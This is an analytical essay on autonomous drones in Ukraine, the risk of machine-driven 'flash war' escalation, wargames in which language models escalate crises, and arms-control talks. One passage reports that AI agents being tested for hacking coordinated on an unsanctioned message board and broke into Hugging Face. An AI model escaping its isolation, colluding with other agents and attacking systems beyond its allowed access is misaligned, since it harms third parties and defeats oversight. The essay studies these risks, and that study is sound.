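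If the officials described the code correctly, the drone was an autonomous weapon, though its choice of target was narrow. People had picked the city, the petrol station and the kind of object, and the software had to find a fuel tank there. The deaths resulted more from the decision to attack a petrol station in a city and from poor flying than from a wrong choice of target. A pilot aiming at the same tanks could have killed the same people, or more if the tanks had exploded. Autonomy did remove the chance for someone to see Bubynets running and turn the drone away.

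A basic Molniya drone reportedly cost about $300 at first. Adding a minicomputer might double or triple that, but it would still cost far less than Russia's better-known Lancet attack drone, which costs about $50,000.

### Earlier claims

Bondar described the strike as the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Each part of that description matters because at least three earlier cases could also be called a first of some kind.

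The most serious is another Russian drone, the V2U, which carries the same Nvidia module and up to 3 kilograms of explosive. Its electric version flies 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025, but no means of communication in those from October and November. In April 2026, three months before the Zaporizhzhia strike, CSIS, where Bondar works, concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous" system and kept developing it "despite resulting civilian casualties". The two statements are compatible if the casualties were all injuries, or if nobody could document a death well enough to tie it to the software. Even so, the July strike seems to have caused the first well-documented deaths rather than the first harm.

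In the study's most striking incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked together. The study treats this as proof that the drones selected their targets, but V2Us recovered the following month still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven. An analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media also gave the module a more modest role, as terminal guidance like the seeker in a missile. The evidence for self-targeting is much stronger for the autumn drones, which had no link for an operator to use.

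Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a report, made public on 10 June 2026, of a test near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly entered "Terminator mode", cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed his account. If he is right, Ukraine used drones that chose their own targets two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Yet in March 2025, Bondar's study, based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, found no real autonomy on the battlefield, and she told Breaking Defense that "We're very far from killer robots." She could have missed a small secret test, but one developer's word is weak evidence that it took place.

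Ukraine officially says it fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person. According to Small Wars Journal, it also prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with terminal guidance. But after losing his post, Fedorov told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine had tested a self-targeting drone with no radio link in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, but had not mass-produced it.

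The earliest weapon that may have chosen its own targets is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish-made drone that forces allied with the government in Tripoli used in Libya in 2020. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that it could attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself or killed anybody in that mode. Many newspapers still took the report as evidence of the first killing by an autonomous weapon.

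The second condition depends more on how often such attacks happen than on which came first. Russia seems to have gone beyond a single trial. Ukrainian officials date the tests in Zaporizhzhia to May 2026 and describe drones arriving in waves. They call the system experimental, while Beskrestnov spoke of mass use, and neither gave a count. The condition is therefore partly met. Armies have attacked with autonomous weapons more than once, but the evidence does not yet show that they do so routinely.

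### Jamming and the shortage of pilots

Scharre's main argument is that people lose control because they react too slowly, but the more common problem in Ukraine is that the radio stops working. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote in an essay quoted by Axe that the drones were "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming". Terminal guidance directly addresses this problem. One of the more advanced examples is the Bumblebee, built by a venture backed by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* reports that once the Bumblebee has been pointed at a target, it can still hit it if jamming cuts off the pilot.

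Pilots are also scarce, and Russia targets them. In RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield* (2025), Fedorov responded to reports that a new Russian unit, Rubicon, was tracking down Ukrainian drone operators. He wanted operators to be able to fly drones from any city in the country, with autonomy as the next stage. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia, and software makes up for that shortage and for operators' inexperience and tiredness. Bondar's 2025 study found that people could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day.

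The Institute for the Study of War also lists faster decisions as a benefit, along with needing fewer operators, overcoming jamming and recognising targets better. Most of these incentives would remain even if both armies made decisions at the same speed.

In *Army of None*, Scharre also discusses jammed communications as a reason to give uncrewed aircraft more autonomy. But a race to react first has no obvious end, whereas jamming stops being a reason to add autonomy once a drone can finish its attack without a radio. An army can also get around jamming with a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control throughout the attack but adds weight and reduces payload and endurance. With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself at the end, but a person still chooses the target. Jamming by itself therefore doesn't explain why Russia went further.

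Stealth and range are plausible reasons for making a drone autonomous. Radio detectors can't pick up a drone that transmits nothing, and Beskrestnov warned that they did not work on the autonomous Molniyas. An autonomous drone can also search for a target where a pilot's signal would not reach.

Nobody can recall a drone without a link after launch, a danger Scharre would recognise. Unlike the runaway weapon in his 2016 report, a V2U explodes only once, so a single faulty drone can do only limited damage. A fault shared by several thousand drones could do far more.

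The contest over jamming has also led to one over deception. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian article from October, discusses dummy targets as a defence against AI guidance. Bondar's 2025 study noted that developers had to keep retraining their software as the enemy found new ways to hide. Each side's programs therefore change in response to the other's, but engineers make the changes between attacks, so people have time to stop or reconsider.

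### Drones against drones

Interceptor drones are the closest case to machines fighting machines. Ukraine uses these small, fast drones to ram or blow up Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Radar or another sensor finds the incoming drone and a pilot flies the interceptor towards it, though on some models software takes over for the final approach. Fedorov's strategy called for stopping at least 95 per cent of incoming drones and missiles, and automation would let the same number of pilots attempt more interceptions. Reaction speed is also a stronger reason to automate interceptions than most drone attacks, because a target in flight is much harder to hit by hand than a parked truck.

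Software on one side could respond to software on the other during such a fight. CSIS reports that V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, and that when air defences bring one down, the rest take evasive action and then regroup. CSIS suggests that they keep track of one another by using cameras to recognise markings painted on their wings, but it cannot confirm this. If an automatic interceptor pursued such a group, its software would adjust to the drones' turns, and their software might adjust to the losses it caused, within seconds and without a pilot.

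That would be interaction at machine speed, but the fight would shrink as it went on, because every successful interception destroys an attacking drone and often the interceptor too. Unlike the Amazon booksellers' programs, an interceptor removes the drone it was responding to, and it cannot launch a second wave or strike a Russian airfield. The nearest hint of anything wider is the May 2025 incident, in which the V2Us reportedly abandoned their planned mission, though vehicles and civilians drew them away rather than an opposing system.

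Crewless weapons can also fight each other while people on the ground control them. ZALA Aero, the Russian maker of the Lancet, says its drones have attacked Ukrainian Magura sea drones that reportedly carried anti-aircraft missiles. The company suggested that AI played a large role once the attack had begun, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human pilot's.

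Gerald Mako argues in Small Wars Journal that swarms which attack without approval would force the other side to automate its defences, raising the risk of a "flash crash" on the battlefield. It is plausible that defences would be automated in response, and interceptors may be the start of this, but a flash crash would require more than automated defence. Russia and Ukraine are already in a full-scale war, so there are few thresholds of escalation left for a burst of drone fighting to cross. Fedorov, who wants robots to do as much of the fighting as possible, described "autonomous drones fighting autonomous drones" as a stage still to come. Even then, the fighting would widen automatically only if one side connected the software that detects attacks to weapons that can strike back at new targets. There is no public evidence that either army has done this.

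## Whether fighting has run away from human control, and what could stop it

There is no documented case since 2018 of opposing automated systems escalating a fight beyond what people intended. This is weaker evidence against Scharre's scenario than it seems, because no two heavily automated forces have yet faced each other in a crisis. It is clearer that there is no adequate safeguard against such escalation. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on principles without explaining how to apply them, and the rules under discussion in Geneva would do little about escalation between automated systems.

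### Four episodes

| Episode | Automated systems on both sides? | Did their interaction escalate the fighting? | Could people stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India's stray missile, March 2022 | No | No | Not the missile, but any response to it |
| US warship firing on US jets, December 2024 | No | No | Not once the missiles were close |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | To some extent | No sign of it | Yes, and they did after four days |
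| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | No, only the attackers | The agents helped each other, with no opponent striking back | Nobody did before the break-in |

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan said the missile spent less than four minutes in its airspace before crashing near the town of Mian Channu, killing nobody. India blamed a malfunction during maintenance and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. Pakistan protested but did not fire back.

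The accident could plausibly have started a flash war between two nuclear powers, but it went no further because people had to decide how to respond. In the border scenario that Heather Roff gave Scharre, Pakistan's systems would have had some authority to respond by themselves, and India would have had only four minutes to explain. The accident supports Scharre's account of how an exchange could start, but it can't show whether machines would have continued it.

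Air defences have kept firing on the wrong aircraft, as Patriots did in 2003. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, on guard against Houthi missiles and drones in the Red Sea, fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier and shot one down. Both airmen ejected. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian crew expecting retaliation shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said that the operator had ten seconds to decide and could not reach his superiors. In both cases people fired because they feared a fast attack, which is the pressure Scharre describes, but no enemy system responded to the shots.

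The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better test because both sides used large numbers of drones. India struck Pakistan on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. Its weapons included the Israeli-made Harop, a drone that can circle until it detects a radar and then dive into it. This creates a small loop between machines, because approaching drones give a defender a reason to switch on radars, which then attract the drones. But the loop ends by itself, as interceptor fights over Ukraine do. People kept control throughout the four days of escalation, and leaders ordered the larger steps, including India's strikes on Pakistani air bases on 10 May. That afternoon, senior officers from the two armies agreed by telephone to stop.

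The largest loss of control happened on computers in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's scoring worked. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, took the attack as a warning about armed agents but wrongly attributed it to only two agents.

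Hundreds of software agents together carried out a break-in that nobody had ordered, in the domain where both Scharre and Tousley expected people to lose control first. But the agents were on the same side, so the break-in resembles the fleet-wide failures in Scharre's 2016 report more than two opponents escalating in response to each other. The essay's other example, the Zaporizhzhia drone, is a poor example of a machine escaping human control, because Russian operators had sent it to the petrol station it attacked.

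### Evidence from wargames

No real war has tested runaway interaction, so researchers have simulated it. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. People played the governments, which had AI and autonomous forces and could choose how much autonomy to give these systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended.

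The players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve, a different reason for delegating from those found in Gaza and Ukraine. A government might give its machines more freedom to frighten its opponent with the risk, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel. Wong and colleagues expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis.

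The game shows that the sequence is conceivable, but not how likely it is. It was a single game, so nobody can say whether the same players would have escalated without autonomous systems. Its designers also had to decide how fast the imaginary machines were and what they would do, so the result partly reflects those assumptions.

Later experiments replaced the human players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play all eight countries in a simulated crisis. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 per cent of them.

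These studies are stronger than RAND's because machines actually made the decisions on both sides and the researchers could repeat the games. But the models played national leaders, a role that no government is known to have given them, and they faced no consequences. The games also proceeded in turns, so they tested whether models make aggressive choices, not whether events move too fast for human supervisors. The studies are better evidence about the advisory systems in Price and colleagues' story than about drone swarms.

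### Do leaders still decide?

Scharre's critics reply that a clash between machines becomes a war only if leaders choose one. An incident in June 2019 supports them. Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz, and President Donald Trump prepared to strike back. The drone had no pilot aboard, which made it easier to hold back, and Trump called off the attack. He said that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

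Every military episode above fits the objection, since none escalated without a human decision. But none of these governments is known to have given machines the authority to retaliate against new targets. Leaders made the final decisions partly because their equipment was not set up to make them, and Scharre's warning concerns what would happen if that changed. Even then, a leader who learned of an automatic exchange after an hour could refuse to continue it. By then, though, the other side might have dead sailors and a public demanding revenge, so refusing would be harder than it was for Trump in 2019.

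Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. India admitted the 2022 missile launch two days later, after Pakistan had made it public. A military whose software had fired without orders might prefer to call the attack deliberate, because admitting the error would reveal a weakness. Outsiders also do not know which air-defence systems ran in automatic mode in May 2025, so a brief exchange between machines could have gone unnoticed, though a large one would be much harder to hide.

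The American and Israeli war against Iran in 2026 was fought at a higher tempo, but the public evidence about automation concerns only one side. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report, says the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day. It also cites media reports that the US military was aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. That rate would be evidence of runaway interaction only if Iranian systems were reacting automatically and driving it up.

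### An incidents agreement for machines

In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed agreements to reduce the risk of a flash war. Their model was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for American and Soviet warships and aircraft operating near each other. The two navies agreed to keep clear of each other, signal their manoeuvres and refrain from simulated attacks. A similar agreement for autonomous systems would set rules for how they behave when they meet an opponent's forces.

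Scharre and Horowitz also suggested marking vehicles to show how autonomous they are and keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas. An exclusion zone around the Senkaku Islands, for example, could prevent the encounter that starts Scharre's Senkaku scenario. Rules that made each side's response weaker than the provocation would let an exchange die out without anyone having to intervene. For nuclear weapons, Scharre and Horowitz wanted strict human control over launches and a ban on uncrewed launch platforms.

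Rival powers would find it hard to verify an agreement on how their drones should behave. A navy can observe how a foreign drone behaves, but it cannot inspect the drone's code, and a software update could change that behaviour overnight. Repeated encounters would still reveal some violations. No two rival powers are known to have concluded such an agreement.

In 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on military AI that dozens of states endorsed. It calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. China and Russia did not join, and the declaration is not legally binding.

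### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have made more progress on nuclear weapons. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them, according to the White House statement reported in Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* (2024). Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI powered nukes*, called this the first such agreement between the two powers and noted that it followed months of reported Chinese resistance to nuclear arms talks. The agreement covers the most dangerous decision, but it would not have prevented the war that Price and colleagues imagined, in which leaders themselves approved the strikes on the advice of software.

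In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents and on faster work towards military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. Such a channel could help stop escalation if it let one government quickly tell the other that a launch was a mistake. This would require the other government to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

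The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work. The pledge could rule out automatic missile defence if taken literally, and neither navy is likely to give that up. A looser reading would count twenty seconds of approval in Gaza as human involvement.

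### Twelve years of talks in Geneva

The only worldwide negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the talks to a 2013 mandate, which led to informal expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016. The parties then created a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the parties told the group to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

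Progress depended heavily on procedure. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during a week of expert talks in March 2026. On 4 September the experts adopted their elements by consensus. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and fundamental changes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

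At the same meeting, Russia argued that existing law was enough and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The United States praised the elements but wanted several more years of expert work, including voluntary exchanges about national practice. China supported further rules in general terms and a mandate acceptable to everyone.

European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in seeking a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian. The same account lists Britain, France and Germany among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement. France had told the September meeting that it could accept a mandate to negotiate, which is consistent with that preference because a negotiated text need not be legally binding.

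The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2027. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC accepts the draft as a sufficient starting point but asks for two additions: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Such objects remain military, unlike a bus, which may carry soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon.

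The opponents are isolated in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 the Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year later the vote was 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and the United States switched from voting in favour to voting against. These resolutions keep the subject on the agenda, but they do not bind states.

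The CCW's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda that day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). By midweek, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference ended on 21 November with a promise to develop new rules within two years, but did not settle whether they would be legally binding, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

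The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument because some states had objected to the word "negotiate", the conference president told AFP (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). It goes further than the 2023 mandate, since the parties now intend to draft an instrument and not just its elements. But they still need consensus, so Russia or the United States can block any draft.

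Some observers want to move the talks to another forum, as states did when they banned landmines and cluster munitions. A treaty among willing states could protect civilians in their wars and put pressure on other states. But it could help stop a flash war only if both likely opponents joined, and the states with the most advanced forces are the least willing to do so.

### Do the draft rules cover escalation?

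The draft rules are almost entirely about the laws of war, which protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December, bans autonomous weapons that cannot comply with those laws, and any use whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws require. It has no provision on how opposing systems should behave when they meet or on warning an opponent about a malfunction. In September the group's chair listed the subjects that the final elements cover, and escalation was not among them.

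A few of the draft's measures could help indirectly. It advises states to limit how long and where a weapon operates, and how many attacks it can make by itself. A drone that may attack only once cannot keep an exchange going, and that limit works even if nobody is watching and the enemy refuses to cooperate. But the limits apply to each system, so they would not restrain a force that kept launching more. The draft also recommends a means of deactivating weapons in time, which has the same weakness as any off switch that only one side uses.

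Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention. That could prevent a weapon sent on patrol from switching to a counterattack on its own. France told the September meeting that limits on such changes were missing from the final elements and needed more discussion.

Like the Pentagon's directive, the definition covers only weapons, so it also excludes the kind of advisory software that started Price and colleagues' imaginary war.

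Protecting civilians and preventing escalation can require different rules. The ICRC's proposed restriction would steer autonomous weapons away from buses and homes and towards warships, missiles and military radars. That would probably save civilian lives, but an attack on a warship or radar could harm no civilians, comply with the laws of war and still be the event most likely to set off an automated counterattack.
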